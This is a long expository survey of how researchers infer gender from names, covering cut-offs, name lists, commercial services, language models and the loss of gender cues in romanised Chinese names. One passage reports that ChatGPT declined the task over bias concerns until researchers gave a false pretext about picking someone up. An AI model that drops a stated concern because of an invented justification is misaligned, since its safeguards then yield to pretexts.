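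Unlisted names and gender-neutral names also need different remedies. A longer list helps with unlisted names. Van Buskirk and colleagues could label 82.1% of their 5,778 academic authors with the Social Security data alone, and 96.8% by averaging 36 sources. A longer list does little for a name like Leslie, which is already well documented, but a birth year or a country may help.

Dropping unlisted names can leave some nationalities underrepresented, while dropping neutral names probably removes somewhat more women than men.

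If a program stores a female share of 0.5 for every name missing from its list, those names can't be told apart from names that are evenly split. The answer "Unknown", which Claude Haiku 4.5 gave for most of the Chinese names in the test by Pipal and colleagues, is ambiguous in the same way. *Harvesting Entities from the Web Using Unique Identifiers* (2015), which collected names attached to 13 million email addresses, avoids the problem by reporting 1,990,290 unrecognised names separately from the 11.6 million with a gender. The 11.6 million include people with names that both sexes use.

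Names with very few records are hard to place in either group. If 80% of people with a name are women, the first ten on record will all be women about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power), and the name will look entirely female. Van Buskirk and colleagues therefore put strongly gendered names with fewer than ten records in a separate low-coverage category. They do not apply this minimum to mixed names, so a name recorded for one woman and one man, which has an entropy of 1 bit, counts as uninformative.

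### Choosing a rule for a purpose

Researchers labelling people should choose a cut-off based on how much error their study can tolerate. The 95% rule is a reasonable default for birth records because it keeps the expected error for each labelled name at 5% or less when the reference and target populations match. It also leaves more people unlabelled than a lower cut-off would.

Estimating the total number of women and men in a group does not require a cut-off. *Harvesting Entities from the Web Using Unique Identifiers* divided the bearers of 331 names between the sexes in proportion to census frequencies, and found that 47% of the people with a recognised name were women. This way, 100 Averys born in 2018 count as about 79 girls and 21 boys. Because the method does not assign a gender to individuals, it cannot show whether women named Avery earn less than men with the same name.

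Neutral names for an experiment need to fall within a much narrower range, because a name too mixed to label may still suggest a gender. In 2018, for example, 79% of babies named Avery were girls, which is too few to label the name female under the 95% rule but too many to treat it as neutral. It is safer to use two cut-offs, for instance 95% for gendered names and 40% to 60% for neutral ones, and to leave out everything in between. The shares should come from birth years that fit the imagined person's age, and each name should have a minimum number of births.

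Experiments with human readers should also include ratings of how masculine or feminine each name seems. Gardner and Brown-Schmidt found that readers switched from "he" to "she" only at names rated somewhat feminine, so readers may still lean toward seeing a name as male even if it is evenly split in the records. Names should be tested separately on language models, because a name that people find neutral may not be neutral for a model.

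Any cut-off loses information when a study is about how feminine or masculine names are. *Any Old Tom, Dick or Harry* (2025), which studies whether the gender associations of first names affect citations, places names on a spectrum from most feminine to most masculine. It cites Coffey and McLaughlin (2009), who found that women with more masculine first names were more likely to become judges than otherwise comparable women. A study that sorted names into female, male and neutral would miss this kind of difference between two women whose names both counted as female.

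When a study needs a cut-off and there is no clear reason to prefer one of two values, the researcher can run the analysis with both. If the result changes between 90% and 95%, for example, it depends on the names in that range, and the study should list them.

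## Assigning a gender to people and measuring the error

Researchers can label people by looking up each first name in a list and comparing its female share with a cut-off, which gives "female", "male" or no label. They also use programs that guess gender from a name's spelling, paid services, a method that pools many lists, and language models. These methods agree about most people, because most people have names that nearly always belong to one sex. For everyone else, some methods guess and others give no label, so a method's measured accuracy depends heavily on whether the tester counts a missing label as an error.

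### Looking names up

VanHelene, Khatri and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring gender from first names*, compared look-ups with paid services on 32,968 authors of cancer trials. They had determined each author's gender from typical first names such as John and Rebecca, web searches and the advice of native speakers. For the look-ups they used *gender*, a free R package that implements the method of *Jane, John … Leslie?*. They assigned each author the more probable gender, without a stricter cut-off.

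| Method | Correct | Wrong | No label | Wrong among those labelled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Look-up, Social Security files | 85.7% | 1.8% | 12.5% | 2.0% |
| Look-up, old census samples | 79.8% | 4.1% | 16.1% | 4.9% |
| Genderize.io | 96.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 2.3% |
| Gender API | 96.1% | 2.7% | 1.1% | 2.8% |

VanHelene and colleagues count a missing label as a failure, and by that measure the free package is clearly worse. But when its Social Security look-up gives a label, it is right about as often as the paid tools. Nearly all of the look-up's shortfall comes from names it doesn't list. The census look-up has a different problem because its samples stop in 1930, while the trials date from 1947 to 2023. It labelled 8.8% of the women as men, and the name it got wrong most often was Nicole.

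The way a two-part first name is written also affects accuracy. VanHelene and colleagues tested four forms: jean-pierre, jean pierre, jeanpierre and jean. Genderize.io gave no label to names with a space and did best when the parts were joined (76.4% correct), while Gender API did best with the space (83.5%). A researcher who formats names the same way for both services will therefore get less accurate results from at least one of them.

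Some look-ups don't use birth records. The free program gender-guesser relies on about 45,000 names that native speakers of various countries checked by hand, and its answers include "mostly male", "mostly female" and "androgynous". *Improving fair name-based prediction of gender in scientific communities* (Guariglia Migliore, D'Agostino and colleagues, 2025) describes Wiki-Gendersort, which finds Wikipedia pages associated with a name and counts words such as "he" and "her". It classifies the name as male if the masculine words are at least three times as common as the feminine ones, or at least 75% of the total. Because it counts words rather than people, one long biography can outweigh several short ones.

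Guariglia Migliore and colleagues also propose a way to choose the cut-off. They check a sample of researchers by hand and calculate precision and recall for each gender. For women, precision is the proportion of people labelled as women who are women, and recall is the proportion of women whom the method labels as women. They then move the cut-off until the figures for women and men are about equal. The balance holds only for people like those in the sample, so a new population needs a new sample.

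### Models that read the letters

A look-up cannot label a name missing from its list, even if the list has a close variant. Hu and colleagues did not find Lilianna in the Social Security data, for example, although Liliana is there. They therefore trained models on the letters of names. In the Social Security data, 34.7% of women and 1% of men have a name ending in "a". If there are as many women as men, 97% of the people whose names end in "a" are women (34.7 / 35.7).

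Their simplest model has four steps:

1. Break every name into strings of one to seven letters.
2. Give each string a weight, which is lower for strings that occur in many names.
3. Multiply the weight by the string's log ratio, which measures how much more common the string is in men's names than in women's.
4. Fit a logistic regression, a standard formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

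Leaving out the weights and a small correction for rare strings, the log ratio is

r = log (share of men's names with the string / share of women's names with the string)

For a final "a", the log ratio is log(0.01 / 0.347), or about −3.5, which is strong evidence that the person is a woman. Longer strings can outweigh shorter ones. For example, names ending in "ua" are 98.1% male, mainly because of Joshua.

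This model did as well as LSTM and BERT, two much more complex neural networks. Yahoo's existing model, which guessed users' gender from the pages they read, had an AUC of about 0.80, meaning it had about an 80% chance of ranking a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman. The models based on names had an AUC about 0.14 higher.

A letter model labels every name, even names from languages it hardly saw in training. It may label Akira female because the name ends in "a", though many Akiras are men. A user who sees only the label can't tell whether it is based on thousands of records or on the last two letters.

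### Paid services

Santamaría and Mihaljević (2018), in *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services*, describe the data that commercial services used at the time. Genderize.io collected names from social networks in 79 countries. Gender API combined government records with data from social networks, and accepted a name only after checking it against several sources. NamSor started from 1.3 million given names and added information about word forms, language and ethnicity. It can also use the surname, which helps with names like Andrea, since Andrea Rossi is more likely to be a man than Andrea Schmidt.

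All three return a confidence figure with the label, but they keep their data private, so users have to rely on published tests, which go out of date quickly. When VanHelene and colleagues resubmitted Santamaría and Mihaljević's test names in 2023, Genderize.io got 92.5% right, up from 80% in the original test, and Gender API rose from 87% to 92.8%. Part of the gain may be specific to these names, which had been public for five years, so vendors could have added them to their databases.

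Error rates also depend on the people being classified. *Do more heads imply better performance?* (2026), a study of scientific teams, chose NamSor after citing a test in which it misclassified about 2%. The researchers then checked NamSor's results for 384 authors in their own data against a hand-labelled list and found 47 errors (12%). The ranking of the services can also reverse. On 200 Persian names in *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025), Genderize.io was right 95% of the time and NamSor 86%.

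### The cultural consensus method

Van Buskirk and colleagues built a free and open alternative from their 36 public sources. They adapted Cultural Consensus Theory, which anthropologists use to work out what a culture believes from informants who may be unreliable. Here the informants are the name lists, and the question is whether each name is female or male. The method is not given the right answers, so it estimates each list's reliability from how well the list agrees with the others.

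Each list has one vote per name, x = 1 if it reports the name as female and x = 0 if male. Each list has a competence c, the probability that it reports the consensus correctly. The method estimates z, the probability that the consensus for a name is female, by alternating between two formulas, starting with c = 0.9 for every list.

The first formula updates the names, using the current competences:

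z = F / (F + M)

F = the product over all lists of [x c + (1 − x)(1 − c)]

M = the product over all lists of [x (1 − c) + (1 − x) c]

F is the probability of getting these votes if the consensus is female, and M is the probability if the consensus is male. Each list that votes female multiplies F by c and M by 1 − c, and each list that votes male multiplies F by 1 − c and M by c.

The second formula updates the lists, using the current values of z:

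c = the average over all names of [x z + (1 − x)(1 − z)]

The method repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose three lists with competence 0.9 vote female, female and male. Then F = 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 and M = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009, so z = 0.081 / 0.090 = 0.9. One female vote cancels the male vote, so z equals the competence of the list that cast the remaining vote. In the second step, this name contributes 0.9 to the averages of the lists that voted female and 0.1 to the average of the list that voted male. If that list is often in the minority, its competence drops. At 0.6, its vote would count for less, and z would rise to 0.324 / 0.330 ≈ 0.98.

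The starting value makes no difference as long as it is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, the votes would cancel out and nothing would change. Below 0.5, the method would treat each list as usually wrong and reverse its votes.

### Does each name have a single consensus?

The formulas assume that every name is, by consensus, either female or male. They do not allow for a name that is male in France and female in the United States, or for one that is evenly split everywhere. Suppose 20 lists vote female and 16 vote male, all with competence 0.9. The four extra votes give odds of 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561 to 1, so z is above 0.999 even though the lists are almost evenly divided. This makes z a poor substitute for the female share, which would be near one half if the votes reflected how people use the name.

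The method also assumes that each list is equally competent for all names, although an American list may be excellent for English names and poor for Korean ones. Multiplying the votes assumes that the lists are independent, so records copied into two lists would count twice.

Van Buskirk and colleagues compared the elaborate model with a simple average of the 36 sources, and the two gave the same label to more than 99% of people. The largest difference in accuracy was about 20 people out of 10,464. The researchers conclude that the model's main use is to check the quality of the sources. Their software package, *nomquamgender*, returns the probability that a name belongs to someone "gendered female" and lets the user choose the cut-off.

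Names that change gender between countries cause errors. The pooled data label Jean and Robin as male, which fits one test set of academic authors but not a second set, of US academics, where the names often belong to women. For names whose gender depends on country or decade, 85% of the labels were correct in the first set and 78% in the second. Without Jean and Robin, the gap between the sets shrinks from 7 percentage points to 3.

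Van Buskirk and colleagues tried to improve accuracy by using records from each person's likely country. They inferred ethnicity from the full name, converted it to one or more countries and looked up the first name again in those countries' records. Accuracy did not change significantly on two test sets and fell on the third. Only 12% of the labels changed. Guessing the country helped little, but the study did not test how much a known country would help.

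### Which names cause the errors

Van Buskirk and colleagues extend their entropy rule into a full classification of names. Names with a clear majority gender are informative, and the number of records determines whether their coverage is high or low. Other listed names are conditionally or weakly gendered, and unlisted names are a separate type.

The three test sets consist of academic authors whose gender earlier researchers had labelled mostly from web pages and photographs, language-processing researchers labelled in a similar way, and US academics who stated their own gender in a survey. The table shows the proportion of people with each type of name and how often the consensus method's label matched the gender recorded in the test set. The figures for unlisted names are calculated from head counts, and those for low-coverage names are the remainder.

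| Type of name | Academic authors (5,778) | Language-processing researchers (10,464) | US academics (7,188) | Labels that match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Informative, high coverage (Mary, David) | 76.2% | 83.2% | 88.0% | about 99% |
| Informative, low coverage | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.8% | about 93% |
| Conditionally gendered (Andrea, Jean) | 9.1% | 6.0% | 5.2% | 78–85% |
| Weakly gendered (Leslie, Kim) | 8.0% | 4.8% | 4.0% | about 70% |
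| Unlisted | 2.8% | 2.8% | 1.0% | no label |

These figures can be used to predict accuracy before labelling anyone. For the academic authors, weighting each match rate by the number of people predicts about 95% accuracy among those with a label, and the measured figure was 95.4%. The share of weakly gendered and unlisted names explains 80% of the variation in performance. A researcher can therefore roughly estimate the error in a new dataset by sorting its names into these types, without knowing anyone's true gender. The estimate will be inaccurate if the list describes the target population badly.

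Van Buskirk and colleagues also ran four paid services on the academic authors. Across these services and the consensus method, accuracy among the people each one labelled ranged only from 93.8% (NamSor) to 95.4% (the consensus method). But NamSor labelled everyone, while the consensus method labelled 97.0%, so NamSor got a larger share of all the authors right, 93.8% compared with 92.5%.

### Guessing "male" for unlisted names

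NamSor labels everyone, which is useful only if its labels for unlisted names contain some information. Van Buskirk and colleagues tested this on the 527 people in the three test sets whose names were missing from all 36 sources. NamSor was right for 71.8%, 76.8% and 76.1% of these people in the three sets. Labelling them all "male", the majority gender in each group, was slightly more accurate than NamSor on two sets, though not significantly, and less accurate on the smallest, where the difference was marginally significant.

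For these names, NamSor is little more accurate overall than the "male" rule, but its labels may still be useful. The rule gets every man right and every woman wrong, so it would be useless for counting women, while a method with the same overall accuracy may spread its errors more evenly. NamSor's confidence scores also reflect the problem, averaging 0.36 for these names and 0.9 for the others. The safest treatment is to leave such names unlabelled and report how many there are.

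### Four measures of error

Most tests of these services have used people whose gender someone else had worked out, sometimes partly from their names. Sebo, Shamsi and Wang (2026), in *Performance of name-to-gender inference*, used marathon results to get self-reported gender and a broad mix of nationalities. They took the first 1,000 women and first 1,000 men from each of the 2025 races in New York, Berlin, Paris, Shanghai, Tokyo and Dubai. Dubai had only 381 female finishers, so they added 619 from Abu Dhabi. After they dropped one man with a missing name, 11,999 runners of 137 nationalities remained. They submitted the names to NamSor, Gender API and Genderize.io in January 2026.

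A runner can end up in one of six groups. Write ff for women labelled as women, fm for women labelled as men and fu for women with no label, and likewise mm, mf and mu for men. Sebo and colleagues use four measures, which appear here with their original names in brackets:

- Total error (errorCoded) = (fm + mf + fu + mu) / everyone
- Misclassification rate (errorCodedWithoutNA) = (fm + mf) / everyone with a label
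- Non-classification (naCoded) = (fu + mu) / everyone
- Direction of error (errorGenderBias) = (mf − fm) / everyone with a label

Coverage is 1 minus the non-classification rate. The direction is negative when a service labels more women as men than men as women. Gender API, for example, labelled 723 women as men and 280 men as women, and left 37 runners unlabelled. Its total error is 1,040 / 11,999, or 8.7%, and its direction is −443 / 11,962, or −3.7 points. It labelled 46.3% of the classified runners as women, although the true figure is 50%.

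| Service | Women labelled as men | Men labelled as women | No label | Misclassification rate | Total error | Direction (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NamSor | 5.1% | 4.5% | 0% | 4.8% | 4.8% | −0.3 |
| Genderize.io | 9.4% | 6.3% | 0.1% | 7.9% | 8.0% | −1.5 |
| Gender API | 12.1% | 4.7% | 0.3% | 8.4% | 8.7% | −3.7 |

NamSor did best, but the comparison isn't quite even. Sebo and colleagues gave each service the input that suits it, so NamSor received surnames as well as first names, while the other two received only first names. In the New York, Shanghai and Tokyo results, they took the first word as the first name, which would be wrong for any runner listed surname first. The totals also depend on who ran, since NamSor's total error falls to 0.7% without the runners from Asia.

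Supplying the runner's nationality lowered total error to 7.5% for both Gender API and Genderize.io and made almost no difference to NamSor. The test on cancer researchers had only the country of the author's institution, which is a weaker clue than nationality because many scientists work abroad. Adding that country cut Genderize.io's wrong labels from 2.6% to 2.1% but raised its missing labels from 1.2% to 2.5%, so the service classified fewer people correctly.

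### What a confidence cut-off costs

Many researchers keep only the labels that a service reports with high confidence. Sebo and colleagues tested this at several confidence cut-offs. With a 90% cut-off and no nationality data, NamSor's misclassification rate fell from 4.8% to 1.1%, but its total error rose from 4.8% to 21.7%.

These two figures imply that NamSor labelled about 79% of the runners at that cut-off and left about 2,500 without a label. The cut-off reduced the number of wrong labels from 577 to roughly 100, but it also removed about 2,000 correct ones, or about four for each error it prevented.

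Whether a cut-off is worth using depends on the study. Total error counts wrong and missing labels equally, and Sebo and colleagues call a tool accurate if its total error is below 10%. NamSor meets that standard only without a cut-off. In a study comparing the salaries of women and men, however, a wrong label may do more harm than a missing one. But Sebo and colleagues warn that a cut-off drops people from some regions, especially Asia, far more often than others, so the remaining sample no longer represents the original one.

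The confidence figures that the services report are worth checking. VanHelene and colleagues grouped names by reported confidence and compared it with actual accuracy. The correlation was 0.91 for Gender API and 0.82 for Genderize.io. A high correlation means that accuracy tends to rise with confidence, but labels with 90% confidence may still not be right 90% of the time. A researcher can test this on a few hundred people whose gender is known.

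### Asking a language model

Researchers began testing chatbots on this task in 2023. Alexopoulos, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Gender Inference*, gave ChatGPT the names of 134,732 Olympic athletes. It sometimes declined and raised concerns about bias, until they wrote that they had to pick the person up and wanted to know whom to look for. Given the full name and the country, ChatGPT had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95.6 out of 100 for women, compared with 92.8 for NamSor. With the first name alone, their scores were nearly the same (91.3 and 91.5). The athletes were a favourable test for a language model, because its training data may have included news reports about them, so it could recognise the person instead of judging the name.

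In *Comparative analysis of automatic gender detection from names*, Domínguez-Díaz, Goyanes and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o gave very stable results when given the same query repeatedly.

Newer tests cover a wider range of models, including some that researchers can run on their own computers. Herrero Solana, González-Salmón and Robinson García (2026), in *Inferring Gender from Author Names with Local LLMs*, tested 25 local models on nearly 200,000 names from 195 countries, taken from Wikidata, a public database linked to Wikipedia. The best had F1 scores above 0.93 for both genders. All the models with more than about 7 billion parameters performed acceptably, and performance improved little beyond 12 to 14 billion.

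Herrero Solana and colleagues also report that every model had higher precision for men and higher recall for women, which they interpret as a tendency to label ambiguous names as male. But that tendency would have the opposite effect. It would lower recall for women, because the models would miss more of them, and lower precision for men, because more of the people labelled men would be women. Either the reported pattern or the interpretation must be the wrong way round.

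Strongly gendered names are easy to classify. In *Evaluating Implicit Biases in LLM Reasoning through Logic Grid Puzzles* (2025), four models that had to choose between "man" and "woman" were right for 98% to 100% of them, and a look-up table would do about as well.

Pipal and colleagues ran a more realistic test on 300 authors cited in political science journals, using models queried in 2026. A research assistant had coded the authors' gender from public profiles, so the test measures agreement with perceived gender. The table includes only authors whom the assistant could code, and the last column is the product of the two before it.

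| Method | Authors labelled | Correct among those labelled | Correct labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 270 | 97.0% | 262 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 258 | 98.1% | 253 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (run locally) | 233 | 97.9% | 228 |
| Genderize.io | 229 | 97.4% | 223 |
| *gender* package for R | 229 | 97.4% | 223 |

The differences in accuracy are too small to matter in a sample of this size, but the differences in coverage do matter. Haiku labelled 45 authors whom Genderize.io could not, which makes language models a good way to fill gaps in a look-up for a mostly Western group of authors.

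Their results on the 10,000 Chinese names were very different. Haiku labelled only 8.2% of the names and matched the majority gender for 85.1% of those, while Genderize.io labelled 79.3% and matched it for 70.4%. Much of Haiku's lead came from skipping hard names. On the 735 names that both labelled, each matched the majority gender for 85.4%. Gemini was still more accurate than Genderize.io on the names that both labelled (87.7% against 80.9%). The models behaved as if they had a confidence cut-off that the user had not chosen and could not see.

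The wording of the request changes that hidden cut-off. Pipal and colleagues tested four wordings on 200 Chinese names. The table shows the coverage of each, then the proportion of its labels that match the majority gender.

| Wording | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asks for the likely gender of an academic author, with "Unknown" allowed | 8% / 94% | 26% / 94% |
| Adds that the research is about Chinese scholarly publishing | 67% / 75% | 62% / 86% |
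| Asks which gender the name is more commonly associated with | 100% / 55% | 81% / 81% |
| Adds five labelled example names | 49% / 77% | 43% / 92% |

With the third wording, Haiku labelled every name, but its answers were not much better than chance. The 94% in the first row is a rough figure because it is based on only about 16 names. Even so, two researchers using the same model and names could get very different data because of one sentence in the prompt. Researchers should publish the exact prompt and test more than one wording on people whose gender they know.

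The way researchers group a model's answers can also affect the result. *Science under Threat?* (2026), a study of economists, asked the model GPT-OSS-120b to choose among "male", "mostly male", "mostly female", "female" and "impossible to know". It then merged "mostly male" with "male" and "mostly female" with "female", and treated "impossible to know" as missing data. Merging puts a name that leans slightly male in the same group as John. Keeping the five answers separate would let researchers check whether the result holds without the "mostly" names.

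The size and balance of a sample can also make a model look more accurate than it is. *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026) compared programs with human judges on 440 user names from a programming forum. The language model LLaMA-3-8B agreed with the judges on 88% of the names, the look-up program genderComputer on 84% and the language model Mistral-7B on 80%. The sample was about 80% male by design, so a program that always answered "male" would also have scored close to 80%. Mistral-7B's average recall across the categories was only 66%, a weakness that its accuracy hides. The judges also made mistakes. The researchers checked 18 names that genderComputer had labelled female and the judges had not, and found that the program was correct about nine.

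## Names that lose or change their gender across languages

NamSor mislabeled 577 of the 11,999 runners in the marathon test, the fewest errors of the three services. Based on the country figures that Sebo and colleagues report, about 478 of those errors were for Chinese runners, who made up only 17% of the field.

Inferring gender from names across languages goes wrong for three reasons. Andrea is a man's name in Italy and a woman's name in many other countries, so it helps to know where the person comes from. A Chinese name can lose its gender cue when written in Latin letters, so it helps to have the original characters. Other names carry little information about gender even in their own language, and asking the person is the only remedy.

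### Andrea, Jean and the value of knowing the country

Sebo (2022), in *How accurate are gender detection tools in predicting the gender*, points out that Andrea is mostly a woman's name in many countries but not in Italy. Jean is usually a man in France and a woman in English-speaking countries. Such names, which Van Buskirk and colleagues call conditionally gendered, look mixed in a list that pools countries but not to a reader who knows the person's background.

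When VanHelene and colleagues submitted cancer researchers' names without specifying a country, Genderize.io and Gender API got Andrea wrong more often than any other name. The Italian men's names Gabriele and Daniele cause the same problem. When the team added countries, Genderize.io most often got Jan wrong, and Gender API most often got Laurence wrong.

Studies disagree about whether using a person's country improves the results overall. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) included country in the classifier for *Researcher population pyramids*, a study of scientists in 58 countries, because earlier work had found that it raises accuracy. Van Buskirk and colleagues found no gain, but they had to guess the country from the name. The table shows two direct tests, one on marathon runners and one on cancer researchers. Each cell gives two percentages of people, the first from the test without country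 information and the second from the test with it.

| People and service | Wrong label | No label | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runners, NamSor | 4.8 → 4.8 | 0 → 0 | 95.2 → 95.2 |
| Runners, Gender API | 8.4 → 7.2 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 91.3 → 92.5 |
| Runners, Genderize.io | 7.9 → 6.9 | 0.1 → 0.6 | 92.0 → 92.5 |
| Researchers, Gender API | 3.0 → 2.7 | 1.3 → 1.3 | 95.8 → 96.0 |
| Researchers, Genderize.io | 2.6 → 2.1 | 1.2 → 2.5 | 96.2 → 95.4 |

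The two tests disagree less than their headline results suggest. With the country added to the query, wrong labels became rarer in four of the five rows and stayed level in the other. Genderize.io lost accuracy on the cancer researchers only because it left more of them unlabelled. This probably happened because it has fewer records for any single country than for the whole world. A researcher could label many of those people by repeating the query without the country when the first returns nothing.

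Adding the country barely improved NamSor's results, most likely because it already had the surname. The country listed for the cancer researchers is also only the one they work in. An Italian man called Andrea at a hospital in Munich is therefore entered as German, which makes the service even more likely to classify him as a woman.

### Chinese characters and pinyin

A Chinese name starts with the surname, followed by a given name of one or two characters. Parents choose the characters for meaning, sound and family tradition, so there is no fixed stock of given names. Each character stands for one syllable. Pinyin is the official system for spelling those syllables in Latin letters, and international journals usually omit its tone marks.

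Du and Zhang (2024), in *For the Misgendered Chinese in Gender Bias Research*, use the syllable "yan" to show how Chinese names can lose their gender cues in pinyin. The character 妍 means "beautiful" and is common in women's names, while 炎 refers to flames and is common in men's names. Both become "yan" in pinyin, and adding the tone mark would not separate them because they have the same tone.

Suppose a name list has 900 women and 100 men called 妍, and 100 women and 900 men called 炎. The female shares are 0.9 and 0.1, so the minimum error in guessing gender from the name is 10% for both. In pinyin, both names become Yan, with 1,000 women and 1,000 men, so the female share is 0.5 and the minimum error is 50%. Collecting more records of people called Yan would not lower this error, and neither would knowing that they are all Chinese.

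According to *This is Not My Gender*, an interactive guide from the Vienna research institute Complexity Science Hub, 37 commonly used Chinese characters are pronounced yì, including 毅 and 薏, which have strong and opposite gender associations. Without tone marks, thousands of characters are written with 375 syllables. The guide estimates that these syllables keep only about 25% of the gender pattern found in the characters.

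That estimate is probably too pessimistic for whole names, since most given names have two syllables. Du and Zhang compared the best available models on 9,800 names from a Chinese census sample, half of them women's. A model given the characters classified 81.5% of the people correctly, and one given only the pinyin classified 71.7% correctly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so pinyin gave roughly two-thirds of the improvement over guessing that characters did.

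Du and Zhang's own model produced the 71.7%. They trained it on 58 million records to predict both a person's gender and the characters of their name from the pinyin. They also trained it to match the gender probabilities of a second model that could see the characters. After training, the model needs only the pinyin. Its total error was 28.3%, compared with 31.3% for NamSor, 34.3% for Genderize.io and 35.4% for Gender API. A simpler approach is to convert each pinyin name into its most likely characters and classify those. In a smaller test on the same names, this was less accurate than working from the pinyin directly (68% against 72%), because it ignores the other characters the person might have.

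The services do even worse when each spelling counts about equally, however many people have it. Sebo tested 20,000 names drawn at random from a list that included each pinyin given name once for each sex it was recorded under. Total error was 53% for NamSor, 65% for Gender API and 90% for Wiki-Gendersort. Names recorded for both sexes were listed twice, so a tool that gives the same answer both times must get one wrong. These names filled 10,923 of the 20,000 places, which makes about 27 percentage points of error unavoidable. But NamSor still failed on 43% of the other 9,077 names.

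A confidence cut-off would not fix these labels. Gender API's average confidence was 83% for the names it got right and 81% for those it got wrong. For NamSor, the averages were 78% and 76%.

### What original characters and native readers add

Characters help identify gender but do not always determine it. *For the Underrepresented in Gender Bias Research* (Pan, Peng and colleagues, 2023) presents the character model behind the 81.5% figure. The model was right for 93.6% of held-out records from its own 58-million-record source, but for only about 81% to 82% of records in two samples from elsewhere. The lower figures are the better guide for researchers, whose data will also come from other sources.

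Gender is hard to infer from Chinese names partly because characters interact. In 胜男, the first character means "win" and the second "male". Both are more common in men's names, but together they form a woman's name meaning "triumph over males". Pan and colleagues found that 1.75% of the names in their data combine characters associated with one gender into a name associated with the other. Reversing the order of the two characters would change the majority gender of 14.77% of names. Tools that score each character separately and multiply the results, such as the popular program Ngender, cannot detect either effect.

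Other names go against the usual associations. Liu Cixin, the male author of *The Three-Body Problem*, and Lin Dan, a male Olympic badminton champion, both have given names written with characters that are more common in women's names.

On the 9,800 census names, the error is about 18.5% with characters and 28.3% with pinyin. VanHelene and colleagues suggest that journals print the characters, but about two-thirds of the pinyin error would remain even if every journal did. That share may grow, since Huang and Wang (2022), cited by VanHelene and colleagues, found that many characters traditionally used for women have become more neutral. Cutting errors by a third is still worthwhile, and the characters are sometimes already available. Complexity Science Hub's *Lost in Transliteration Chinese Names*, a related project, collected 81,177 scholars' names from 65,244 physics papers in China's main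 academic database to work on gender inference from the original script.

Native readers are most useful for recognising which names are neutral. Two bilingual assistants checked 250 of Sebo's names against the characters and found no errors in the spelling or recorded gender, but judged that 124 were not specific to either sex. If the characters had been missing, the assistants could not have recovered them. In the experiments in *The Legibility Gap*, even Chinese and Korean participants gained little from a shared background when they saw names in Latin letters.

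### Names with weak cues in their own language

The problem also occurs outside East Asia, including in India and Nigeria. Banerjee, Dutta and colleagues (2024), in *Gender Representation and Bias in Indian Civil Service Mock Interviews*, studied 888 videos of candidates practising for India's civil service exam. Two people labelled the candidates' gender from the videos, using cues such as clothing and the pronouns interviewers used. An expert social scientist who saw only the names struggled with the gender-neutral ones.

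The expert's agreement with the full labels was 0.81 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the expert labelled about the right number of candidates as women, the two sets of labels matched for roughly 91% of candidates. On a similar task, GPT-3.5 scored 0.91 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.89. The models' training data may cover more Indian names than one expert knows, but it may also include some of the candidates themselves, since many had appeared in the news for their exam results.

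Indian names can also indicate gender outside the first name. Kaur, which means "princess", is a Punjabi last name that only women have. A look-up that uses only first names misses the most reliable clue in such a name.

Some names in Yoruba, a West African language, contain a gendered word. Ajíbóyè finds in *The Morphology, Semantics And Sociolinguistics Of Yoruba Names* that names containing *baba* (father) or *akin* (valour) are exclusively masculine, while those containing *iya* (mother) or *ewa* (beauty) are almost always feminine. But only certain birth names can be sorted by gender this way. For Igbo, a Nigerian language, Onukawa (2000) estimated that about 90% of names are specific to one gender and the rest are neutral.

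Yoruba and Igbo use the Latin alphabet, so romanisation cannot explain their gender-neutral names. Onukawa's estimate implies that most Igbo names would be easy to classify with a good list, so a program that returns "unknown" for nearly all of them is using a poor list.

### Error rates by region and country

Sebo and colleagues broke down the marathon results by the runners' nationality. The table gives total error (wrong and missing labels together) when the services had no country information. For each service, they report only the five countries with the highest error among those with at least 20 runners, so a dash means the country was not among that service's worst five.

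| Nationality | NamSor | Gender API | Genderize.io |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All of Europe | 0.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| All of Asia | 12.8% | 18.6% | 17.3% |
| Singapore | 30.0% | 40.0% | 50.0% |
| China | 23.3% | 27.8% | 26.0% |
| Hong Kong | – | 40.4% | 36.5% |
| Taiwan | – | 29.7% | 18.9% |
| Malaysia | 9.5% | – | 23.8% |
| South Korea | 10.8% | – | – |
| Philippines | 8.7% | – | – |
| Ethiopia | – | 28.1% | – |

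NamSor's 12.8% error rate for Asia comes mostly from Chinese runners. The published rates imply about 4,100 Asian runners and 524 errors. China accounted for 2,052 of those runners and 478 of the errors. NamSor was wrong about only 2% of the other Asian runners, more than half of whom were Japanese. The Asian figure would therefore mislead a researcher whose data has mostly Japanese or mostly Chinese names.

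The rates for the smaller groups are rough. Singapore's 30%, 40% and 50% would fit a group of 20 runners, where each runner accounts for five percentage points.

In Asia, Gender API also mislabelled more women as men than men as women, a difference equal to 8.6% of the runners it classified. Du and Zhang found the same bias towards men in all three services when classifying their Chinese names.

Accuracy varies similarly by country for cancer researchers' names. Genderize.io and Gender API correctly identified the gender of over 98% of authors in Germany but less than 82% in South Korea, China, Singapore and Taiwan. VanHelene and colleagues call their overall results a likely best case because those four places account for 3.4% of the authors they tested but 45.6% of those whose gender they had not determined.

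### When the first word is a surname

These figures depend on how the marathon test identified first names. For New York, Shanghai and Tokyo, Sebo and colleagues used the first word of each runner's name. In Chinese or Japanese order that word is the surname, so Liu Cixin would be recorded with the first name Liu. These surnames carry no information about gender, so in a group that is half women, labels based on them would be wrong about half the time.

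When a service returned no gender, the researchers swapped the two parts of the name and tried again. This didn't catch every case, because a surname that also exists as a first name, such as Kim, would get a gender and so not trigger the swap.

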